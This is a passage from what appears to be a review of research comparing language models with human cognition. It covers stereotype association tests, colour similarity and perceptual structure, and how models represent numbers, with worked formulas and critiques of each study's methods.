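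Reasoning might weaken a model's stereotyped associations by making it rely less on word statistics in general, or by letting it apply social norms that it learned in training. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words like "cause" and "restore", which developers are unlikely to have trained models to treat equally. The models tended to pair "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good things, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any of them. This result favours the social norms explanation, though the test used only eight such words. The effect of reasoning also varied between stereotypes. It greatly reduced the association of Black people with guilt but barely affected the one between skin tone and pleasantness, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many uses unrelated to people.

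No people took this version of the test, so we can't tell whether Claude's 0.59 or its 0.18 is closer to a human score. People also give less stereotyped answers when they have time to reflect. So a prompted score depends on the associations a model learned from text, its later training, and how it produces the answer.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to the original IAT by using questions with correct answers. A model saw a word such as "salary" and had to choose between two pairs of categories. In some trials the pairs followed the stereotype (male and career, or female and family), and in others they went against it (female and career, or male and family). "Salary" belongs with career in both cases, so a model that follows the rule can ignore gender. The researchers measured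 interference as

ΔP = P(correct when the pairs fit the stereotype) − P(correct when they do not)

They excluded refusals and badly formatted answers from this calculation, because a model that refuses more often when the pairs go against a stereotype could otherwise seem to make more mistakes. Such answers were rare in all three models.

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
| --- | --- | --- |
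| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Claude's effect of 0.086 (95 percent credible interval from 0.026 to 0.173) amounts to about seven more errors in 80 trials. Gemini's effect for careers was small but credible, while its effect for science and both of GPT-5's effects could be zero. Therefore, not every language model shows human-like interference, at least with this prompt.

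GPT-5 may still have the associations despite this result. People also choose the right key most of the time on the IAT, and the effect appears mainly in their speed. A test that counted only errors could miss the effect in a careful person or in a model that sorts nearly every word correctly. Cohen and Kincaid likewise say that a lack of interference does not prove neutrality. They used one form of the prompt and did not test other wordings.

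### The same task for people and models

Most of these comparisons set a model's score on one task beside a human score from another. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) used free association, which works the same way for people and models. In a large existing dataset, people had seen one of about 12,000 words at a time and written the first three words that came to mind. Each word had 100 sets of answers. Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku had each given 100 sets of answers to the same words.

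The researchers turned each set of answers into a network, with stronger links between words that more answers connected. They measured how closely two words are related by simulating activation that spreads along the links. Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units of activation and has links of strength 30 to "mother" and 10 to "nurse". In each step, a word keeps half of its activation and divides the rest among the words it links to, in proportion to the strength of each link. After one step, "woman" has 50 units, "mother" 37.5 and "nurse" 12.5. After many steps, the researchers can compare how much activation has reached "compassionate" from "woman" and from "man".

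Abramski and colleagues did this for five pairs of gendered words and 50 adjectives, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. All four networks contained the stereotypes. They were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's, so the models did not exaggerate human gender stereotypes here.

For other groups, the researchers tested whether activation from a word such as "muslim" tended to reach words that people rate as positive or negative. In the human network, "African" had more negative associations than other ethnic terms, and it also had negative associations in all three models. The human network linked "muslim" with relatively negative words, but the models' networks linked it with more positive ones. For sexual orientation, the human network showed almost no difference between groups, while all three models showed one. Abramski and colleagues suggest that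 developers' attempts to correct biases may have pushed some associations too far the other way, but they did not compare the models before and after such training.

These comparisons are more direct than those between WEAT and the IAT, but their results still depend on how the data are analysed. Words with many links receive more activation whatever their meaning, much as frequent names end up near positive words in word2vec, so the researchers had to adjust for the number of links. Two common adjustments gave similar patterns for gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but different ones for political parties.

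With one adjustment, the human network linked Republicans more strongly with anger and fear and Democrats more strongly with joy and trust, while Llama 3 showed the reverse. With the other adjustment, the human network linked Republicans more strongly with all eight emotions tested, including joy and sadness. The researchers preferred the first adjustment because a theory of emotion predicts that opposite emotions go with opposite parties. That choice is reasonable, but it means the human pattern can't count as independent support for the theory, and the contrast with Llama 3 depends on accepting the theory.

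## Colour and other sensory similarities

The only standard for judging people's ratings and associations is what other people answer. For colour there is also a measured standard. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced CIELAB, which gives every colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for its position between green and red, and b* for its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours approximates how different they look:

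ΔE = √( (ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)² )

In the CIELAB colour space, where distance approximates how different two colours look, reds at (50, 40, 20) and (53, 44, 20) are 5 units apart, about twice the smallest difference that people can notice under controlled conditions (2.3 units). Equal steps in RGB codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen emits, can look very unequal.

A model trained only on text has never processed light or pictures, so if its colour words are arranged like the colours in CIELAB, the arrangement must come from the way people write.

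### Colour words and Munsell chips

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour terms with the colours they name. They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English had named 330 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples with known CIELAB coordinates, and took vectors for 18 colour terms from BERT and similar models. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether similar colours had names with similar vectors, and linear regression to test whether the vectors could predict the coordinates.

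Both methods found a significant match. The static embedding fastText also did well, which suggests that much of the arrangement comes from which words occur near each other.

The match was better on average for warm colours, such as red and yellow, than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to research on efficient communication by Edward Gibson and colleagues, who found in 2017 that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones. They proposed that this is because the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds such as sky and leaves tend to be cool. If so, text would contain more information for telling warm colours apart.

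The difference also depended partly on grammar and on how often a colour term occurs in set phrases. The phrase "red tape", for instance, gives no information about what red looks like. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on correlations across a small set of terms.

### Learning a changed colour code from examples

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) used 367 named colours to test whether a model can connect its colour words to RGB codes after seeing only part of the colour range. Each prompt gave 60 codes with their names, mainly shades of red plus the primary and secondary colours. The model then had to name a new code, such as one for a shade of blue.

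Web pages contain many tables of colour names and codes, so the model could have memorised the answers. To control for this, the researchers rotated the whole set of codes, which changed the codes but kept the distances between colours the same. A quarter turn around the blue axis, for example, would give red the usual code for yellow, and yellow the usual code for green. In another version, they assigned names to codes at random, which changed the distances too.

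| Codes | GPT-3, first answer correct | GPT-3, one of three correct | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), one of three correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23% | 34% | 19% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% | 18% |
| Random | 11% | 13% | 16% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with the original ones, but much worse with random ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a memorised look-up table could hardly produce this result, and that GPT-3 must have used the relations among the colours.

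The scoring was lenient, though, because any part of the right name counted, so "red" was a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". The examples included blue, so GPT-3 could get "navy blue" right by repeating the name of the example with the nearest code, and this would work just as well after a rotation. But Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern, with lower scores, when they accepted only exact names, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

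### Ratings in six sensory domains

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours are. Each prompt included three example pairs with their human ratings to show how the scale is used. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one item for another. If p(x, y) is the probability that people identify x as y, the similarity is

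s(x, y) = √[ p(x, y) p(y, x) / ( p(x, x) p(y, y) ) ]

Suppose people recognise one flavour 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time. If they mistake the first for the second in 10 percent of trials and the second for the first in 20 percent, the similarity is √((0.1 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.4)), or 0.25.

| Domain | Items | Description in the prompt | Correlation with people (best model) |
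| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 25 tones | frequency in hertz | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | hex codes | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 sounds | phonetic symbols | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | names | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | names | 0.42 |

A hex code is an RGB code in another notation. The three highest correlations are for the domains whose prompts contained a physical measurement. A program that only subtracted one decibel value from another would probably match people's judgements of loudness well. The gap between loudness and taste may therefore be due more to how the prompts described the stimuli than to how much text reveals about each sense.

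Subtraction can't explain all of the models' ratings. Western listeners find two tones especially similar when they are an octave apart, meaning that one has twice the frequency of the other. Like the listeners' ratings, the models' ratings fell as the tones moved apart but rose sharply at exactly one octave. When the researchers used GPT-3's ratings to arrange the tones in three dimensions, the tones formed a spiral with one turn per octave. GPT-4's ratings of colours similarly produced the familiar colour wheel. But GPT-4 may have rated the tones by applying music theory rather than anything it had learned about how they sound. Writers on music often discuss octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned them when asked to explain its ratings.

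For consonants, GPT-4's correlation with the average over all the human raters was 0.57, while the correlation between two halves of the raters was only 0.46. Marjieh and colleagues say that GPT-4 is on par with people here, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the average over all the raters is less noisy than the average over half of them. If 0.46 is the uncorrected correlation between the halves, a perfect model could reach about 0.79.

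Training on pictures does not seem to explain GPT-4's results, because its lead over the average of the other two models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each). In the study of sensory and motor ratings, by contrast, the gains were larger on more visual scales.

The language of the prompt also affected how GPT-4 named colours. GPT-4 and people chose one of 15 names for each of 330 Munsell colours, in English or Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used *siniy* most often for 18 of the colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It received the same hex codes in both languages, so it must have learned the distinction from Russian usage. Its naming still differed from people's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping of the colours, GPT-4 scored 0.59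 against English speakers, while an earlier laboratory experiment with people scored about 0.74. GPT-4 also used "turquoise" for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

### Matching colours without labels

RSA compares red with red and blue with blue because the researcher tells it which colours correspond. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, removed this information. Given only two tables of dissimilarities, an algorithm had to work out which colour in one table corresponds to which colour in the other. It looks for the weights Γ that minimise

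Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j for people, D′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity of colours k and l for the model, and Γᵢₖ is large if the algorithm pairs i with k. A pairing is good if colours that are far apart for people have partners that are equally far apart for the model.

Take red, orange and blue, with these invented dissimilarities:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
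| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red–orange | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Red–blue | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Orange–blue | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

For model A, the squared differences for the correct pairing sum to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, and every other pairing has a larger sum. Model B also has red close to orange and both far from blue, but it puts orange slightly farther from blue than red is. The correct pairing then has a sum of 0.09, while exchanging red and orange gives only 0.03. The algorithm therefore gets two of the three colours wrong, although model B has the broad categories right. RSA would still give model B a correlation of 0.5.

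In the human data, 426 people with typical colour vision rated the similarity of pairs from a set of 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, without example ratings. The researchers also computed distances in RGB and CIELAB, and collected ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. The table compares each of these with the ratings from people with typical vision. Guessing would correctly match 1.1 percent of the colours.

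| Compared with typical vision | RSA correlation | Colours matched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's colour similarity ratings and CIELAB distances correlate about equally well with human ratings, but only GPT-4's ratings are detailed enough to identify individual colours. GPT-4 can't have produced its ratings just by computing distances from the colour codes, because neither RGB nor CIELAB distances gave the same match with human ratings.

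The test also counts it as an error when the algorithm pairs a colour with a nearly identical shade, and many of GPT-3.5's wrong matches were between similar colours. An evenly spaced colour wheel looks the same when rotated, so a small distortion could shift many colours away from their correct partners at once. CIELAB's 4.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that it describes colour vision only slightly better than chance.

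Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's hidden states, so their result covers only its prompted judgments. The human raters came from an English-speaking region and GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English, which may have raised the agreement between them.

### Figurative names and hidden states

People often describe colours with phrases rather than basic words. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours and their English names, such as "rotten meat red" and "stretchy sweater pink", from a website where users can name any colour. They repeated the comparisons of Abdou and colleagues with BERT, two other early language models and fastText. Agreement between the vectors and the colours was generally low, and it was lower for names with higher automatic subjectivity scores.

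Yet the models were good at relating the colour names to each other. Given ten or more example comparisons, they had to fill the gap in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", choosing from 81 comparatives. They often ranked the right word first, even for subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned some structure from language but can't translate it into colour.

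The low agreement may also come from ambiguous names. If one user calls a dark red "funeral roses", another might choose black or white for the same phrase. The study did not test how well people can guess the colour from the name, so there is no noise ceiling for the models' scores.

In October 2026 the same researchers, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, published *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, in which they examined every layer of six newer open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states over each colour description and compared the results with CIELAB, using a form of CKA. They also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages.

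Agreement with CIELAB was between 0.0 and 0.2, while agreement between languages was between 0.15 and 0.7. Both were highest in early layers and tended to fall towards the output. For colour descriptions, agreement with CIELAB peaked between layer 0 (the fixed starting vectors) and layer 6, in models with 26 to 42 layers, although the paper's abstract places the peak in "intermediate" layers. By the last layer, agreement had fallen by about 80 percent. The researchers suggest that later layers specialise in predicting the next word, which doesn't require them to preserve how alike colours look.

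The researchers conclude that the models learn an arrangement of colour language that is partly shared between languages but only weakly related to perception. The evidence for the shared arrangement is weaker than it looks. Agreement between languages may be higher because both sets of representations come from the same model and some colour words share pieces across languages. Small samples can also raise CKA. When the researchers reduced the English data from 4,677 descriptions to 122, final-layer agreement with CIELAB rose to between 0.08 and 0.17. Several of the other languages had only 160 to 300 descriptions, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

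### Why agreement can be both high and low

In one study, 91 percent of GPT-4's colours matched people's, while in others, newer open models barely agree with CIELAB. These results are compatible because the studies differ in at least four ways.

A hex code specifies a colour exactly, and a prompted model can use what it has learned about hex codes, colour theory and people's ratings. A description such as "garden's darkest night" could refer to several colours, and the model's hidden states for it also contain information about gardens and night. This information affects the similarities even though it has little to do with colour.

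Agreement with CIELAB also depends on the kind of colour name. In the 2026 study, peak agreement was 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "dark green", compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for other descriptions. Abdou and colleagues used single colour terms, for which agreement is easier to achieve.

The measures also test different properties of the vectors. A linear probe on layer 6 of the open model Mistral 7B separated warm from cool colours with 96.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CKA was still low in the same model because colour accounted for little of the difference between the vectors. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers with better agreement also do better on such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they tested were significant.

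CIELAB differs from human ratings. A model that perfectly reproduced the ratings in the study by Kawakita and colleagues would have an RSA correlation of only 0.71 with CIELAB. A shortfall against CIELAB is therefore not always the model's error, although this difference can't explain agreement near zero.

GPT-4 is also much larger than the open models, and none of these studies ran both tests on the same model. A fair comparison would prompt an open model with hex codes, then measure its hidden states for the same codes.

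Models can still have difficulty with colour when they are shown pictures. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks. They used GPT-4o's ratings to arrange the rocks in eight dimensions, then rotated the result to fit the human dimensions. The correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red versus green. With ten dimensions, the red versus green correlation rose to 0.80. Hue therefore affected GPT-4o's ratings, but less than it affects people's. Similarly, Gemini seldom used colour to choose between the THINGS photographs.

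### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. Armin Saysani and colleagues, whose research Abdou and colleagues cite, found that blind participants judged similarities among colour words much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Language can therefore teach people a good deal of colour structure, which makes it less surprising that a model can learn some from text.

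Blind people's knowledge of the colours of particular things is less complete. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by appearance. The groups agreed fairly well on size, shape and texture, with some exceptions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people find it the easiest of these properties to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering descriptions.

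In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

Brain recordings show that similar judgments can also depend on different processes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people lay in a brain scanner and judged how similar colour words were. In sighted people, activity in part of the visual cortex reflected how similar the colours were, whereas in blind people, activity in language-related regions did.

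## Numbers and the mental number line

Whole numbers are evenly spaced, so 9 is exactly as far from 8 as 2 is from 1, but people do not treat these two steps as equal. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they picked the larger of two digits. That experiment and later ones found three regularities:

- Distance effect: people are faster when the numbers are farther apart, so they compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2.
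- Size effect: at the same distance, people are faster with smaller numbers, so they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9.
- Ratio effect: people are faster when the larger number is a bigger multiple of the smaller one.

The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and others explain these effects with a mental number line on which larger numbers lie closer together, roughly as their logarithms do:

ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69

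ln 9 − ln 8 = 0.12

On this logarithmic line, the step from 1 to 2 is almost six times as wide as the step from 8 to 9. The distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio, because ln a − ln b = ln(a/b), so 10 is as far from 20 as 1 is from 2. If people need more time to compare points that are close together, all three effects follow.

Reaction times can't prove that the mental number line is logarithmic, because an evenly spaced line would produce the same effects if people's sense of a number's position became less precise as the numbers grew. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) summarises other evidence for compression. Young children and adults with little schooling place numbers on a physical line in a roughly logarithmic way. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but some compression remains when people estimate or deal with large numbers.

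### What replaces reaction time

A language model's response time depends on the length of the prompt, not on how hard the comparison is. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) therefore used the cosine similarity between the vectors for two numbers instead, assuming that more similar vectors correspond to a slower comparison. They found all three effects in models' vectors for numbers without any context.

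Of the three effects, the size effect is the best evidence of compression, because only it requires 8 and 9 to be closer together than 1 and 2. Evenly spaced vectors would also show the distance effect. They would show much of the ratio effect too, because pairs of numbers from 1 to 9 with a large ratio also tend to be far apart.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, replaced reaction time with GPT-3's confidence in its answer:

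confidence = P(right answer) / [ P(yes) + P(no) ]

GPT-3's confidence is the probability it gives the right answer, divided by the combined probability it gives "yes" and "no". If it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, and "yes" is right, its confidence is 0.75. GPT-3 was too certain when asked directly which of two numbers was larger, so the prompts first assigned the numbers to x and y and then asked whether x was less than y. Confidence rose with the distance between the numbers, and also with the difference in size between two animals. It did not rise with the distance between two letters of the alphabet, and GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. GPT-3 therefore doesn't seem to compare the items of every ordered list by their positions on a line.

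### The same numbers in different sentences

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied the cosine measure to the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences that gave them different roles. Some sentences counted things ("I have a total of 3 apples"), while others compared numbers, did arithmetic, named the next or previous number, or described a number as odd or prime. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

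In BERT, all three effects were stable across the counting, comparison, arithmetic and ordering tasks. The mathematical model showed clear distance and ratio effects, but its size effect depended on the sentence. It appeared for "a number bigger than two is three" and for the sentence about the number after two, but not for the corresponding sentences with "lower than" and "before". The size effect is the best evidence of compression, so that evidence was missing from some tasks in the model with the most mathematical training.

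The researchers also used Procrustes analysis to align the nine numbers from one task with those from another. The average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers. But in the mathematical model, the vectors for different tasks varied in mostly different directions. The main directions for one task usually accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in another, although linear maps could match the two sets closely (average correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90). The direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the direction for size (88.8 degrees). For prime and composite numbers, the angle was 68.8 degrees, probably because larger numbers are more often composite.

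Hu and colleagues conclude that tasks share the relations among the numbers but not the vectors. This is plausible, but nine numbers are few for such a test, and the correlations are inflated because the linear maps were chosen to maximise them.

### Similar values and similar digits

Larger numbers raise a problem that single digits do not, because two of them can look alike without being close in value. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One is a compressed numerical distance:

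d(x, y) = 1 − exp( −|ln x − ln y| )

This simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. (The researchers added a tiny constant to each number because ln 0 is undefined.) The other is the edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one number into the other.

| Pair | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 and 100 | 0.01 | 3 |
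| 199 and 999 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 785 and 791 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 785 and 685 | 0.13 | 1 |

The models' ratings reflected both distances. The researchers also wrote the numbers as int(199) or str(199), programming notation for a whole number and a string of characters. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models.

| Format | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
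| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

With numerical distance measured on an evenly spaced scale instead of a compressed one, numerical distance and edit distance together explained only 57 percent of the variation for plain numbers. The format changed how much each distance mattered, but both still had an influence. This was also true when GPT-4o received the numbers in base 4, an unfamiliar notation. Edit distance then explained 43 percent of the variation in its ratings, and numerical distance explained 30 percent.

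Similar digits can also cause wrong decisions. In one problem, the models had to choose between test tubes containing a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million when they needed 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37 percent of such three-digit problems and 47 percent of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in only 0.02 and 0.41 percent, although its similarity ratings depended heavily on edit distance. Its ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether it can tell which concentration is closer.

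Marjieh and colleagues see a meaningful difference here between models and people, but they compared the models with the formula above, not with ratings from people. People might also call 199 and 999 similar because they share two digits. Psychologists have found that people process the tens and units of a two-digit number partly separately, so human comparisons don't depend on value alone either.

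### Logarithmic, linear, digit and periodic codes

Researchers who examine hidden states disagree about how models represent numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues report logarithmic compression. They gave six models prompts that repeated numbers, such as "12=12, 95=95, 1003=", and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They found the direction in which the hidden states varied most, measured the gaps between the groups along it, and summarised those gaps with β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. A linear number line has a β of about 10, because 1,000 is ten times as far from 100 as 100 is from 10. On a logarithmic line the gaps between groups are equal, so β is 1.

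They then repeated the analysis with a direction fitted to the numbers' actual values.

| Model | β, direction of greatest variation | β, direction fitted to values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In every model, the spacing of numbers along the direction of greatest variation is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. But in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers only loosely follow their numerical order along this direction, with a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other models. The spacing is less compressed along the fitted directions, and is roughly linear in Mistral, although Mistral's β is very uncertain.

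The choice of numbers also makes it hard to distinguish a number's size from its length. The numbers in each group have about one more digit than those in the group before, so a direction that recorded only the number of digits would also have a β of 1. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random letters, Pythia and Mistral still arranged the strings largely by length, with rank correlations of 0.89.

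Fangwei Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes predicted values that correlated highly with the actual numbers, and concluded instead that the spacing of numbers is linear. The two results are compatible, because a regression can combine several minor directions to recover a linear scale even when a curve dominates the distances between vectors. But the probes seldom predicted the exact number, which is a problem for using a linear code to explain arithmetic.

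*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that probes for the logarithm of a number have a low error but become unreliable for deciding which of two numbers is larger when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two. A classifier trained directly on the comparison generally did better, and much better in four of seven open models. The hidden states of those four models therefore seem to contain the result of the comparison as well as the rough size of each number.

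Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models represent each digit separately. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to map the hidden state for a number to one point per digit, on a separate circle for each digit:

point for digit t = ( cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) )

On this circle, 9 is next to 0 as well as to 8. The probes recovered every digit of an unseen number in 91 percent of cases for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral. Similar probes for most other bases seldom exceeded 20 percent, and a probe that read the whole value from one large circle was exactly right less than 1 percent of the time. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found digits arranged in a circle in deeper layers.

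Llama's errors also fit the idea that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. An error of exactly 100 is easy to explain if the model keeps the digits separately, but not if it works with a slightly noisy total. When Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, it was right for 94 percent of pairs that differed in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. Larger distances therefore did not make the task reliably easier, which is evidence against a human-like distance effect in Llama's answers, regardless of how similar its number vectors are by cosine.

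But a model might encode a number's approximate size even if its exact value can't be recovered. In Dehaene's theory, people represent numbers in three formats (digits, words and approximate magnitudes), so finding that a model represents digits separately doesn't by itself show that it differs from people.

Other researchers describe the vectors in terms of periodic components, which rise and fall at regular intervals as the numbers increase. A component with a period of 10, for example, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, as well as in GloVe and fastText. The same periods even appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text.

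A strong component does not guarantee that a model can use it. The researchers trained several small models on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its vector. They scored the classifiers with

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, scored 0.85, which corresponds to 87 percent accuracy. An older type of network (an LSTM) scored near 0, although its period-10 component was stronger. Its vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups overlapped.

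### An attempt at reconciliation

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from different methods. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between their hidden states with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 for ordinary differences. Logarithmic differences also fit better in every later layer he tested in Mistral and Qwen models.

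He then estimated how much of the variation in these distances depended on size and how much on the number of digits. Log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent, and digit count for 8 to 15 percent. He calls these figures partial R² in one place and unique variance in another. Those are different quantities, but log magnitude has the larger share by either measure.

This result doesn't settle the dispute with Levy and Geva, because their code represents which digits a number contains, not how many it has. The choice of numbers also makes digit or periodic codes hard to detect, since almost all of the 26 numbers, apart from 1 to 9, end in 0. Cacioli planned to look for periodic components only if the other predictions fitted badly, and they didn't, so he never ran that test.

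In a second study, Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked more closely at the points where numbers gain a digit. He compared the logarithmic distance with a version that adds a fixed amount when two numbers have different digit counts:

d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if the digit counts differ

For numbers from 4 to 20, the addition raised the RSA correlation in all six models, by an average of 0.02 to 0.09. For numbers from 70 to 130, the gain was 0.16 to 0.48. An artificial boundary at 150, where nothing changes, produced gains of only 0.01 to 0.04 in four of the models.

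The logarithmic distance from 70 to 130 is only 0.62, less than the added 1, so around 100 the improved prediction mostly separates two-digit numbers from three-digit ones. In the model Phi-3.5 Mini, the best correlation in this range was 0.58 with the added 1 and 0.18 without it. Logarithmic compression describes the broad arrangement from 1 to 1,000 well, but over a narrow range the number of digits can matter more.

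Extra tokens alone don't explain the jump at 10, because Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999 and its hidden states still showed the jump. Some of the models, including Llama, could not reliably label numbers as having one digit or two, so the jump doesn't depend on being able to name the categories.

### Number sense or number frequency

People have a rough sense of quantity from infancy, before they can read numerals. A model trained on text has only the numerals and the words around them, so its compressed number line may have a different origin, possibly how often each number appears in writing. Cacioli found that in half a million web documents, the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^−0.77, so 10 is about six times as common as 100.

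According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Suppose each number gets space on a line in proportion to its frequency. If frequency falls as 1/n, the position of n is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

which is a logarithmic line. Neuroscientists have used the same theory to explain compression in the senses of animals.

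The measured frequencies don't fit this simple version of the theory exactly. If frequency falls as n^−0.77, position should grow roughly as n^0.23, which makes the gap from 100 to 1,000 almost three times as wide as the gap from 1 to 10. The models' best-fitting exponent was about 0.01, which makes the two gaps nearly equal. Cacioli argues that a broad range of frequency patterns would give approximately logarithmic spacing, but the models' spacing is still more compressed than this calculation predicts.

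He also tested 26 nouns with the same frequencies as the numbers. Their arrangement followed meaning rather than frequency, so differences in frequency alone do not make words form a compressed line. The contexts in which numbers appear could also cause the compression. People write about 800 and 900 in much the same situations, but 1 and 2 have many distinct uses. If writers round large numbers because their own number sense is imprecise, a model could even pick up some human compression from their text.

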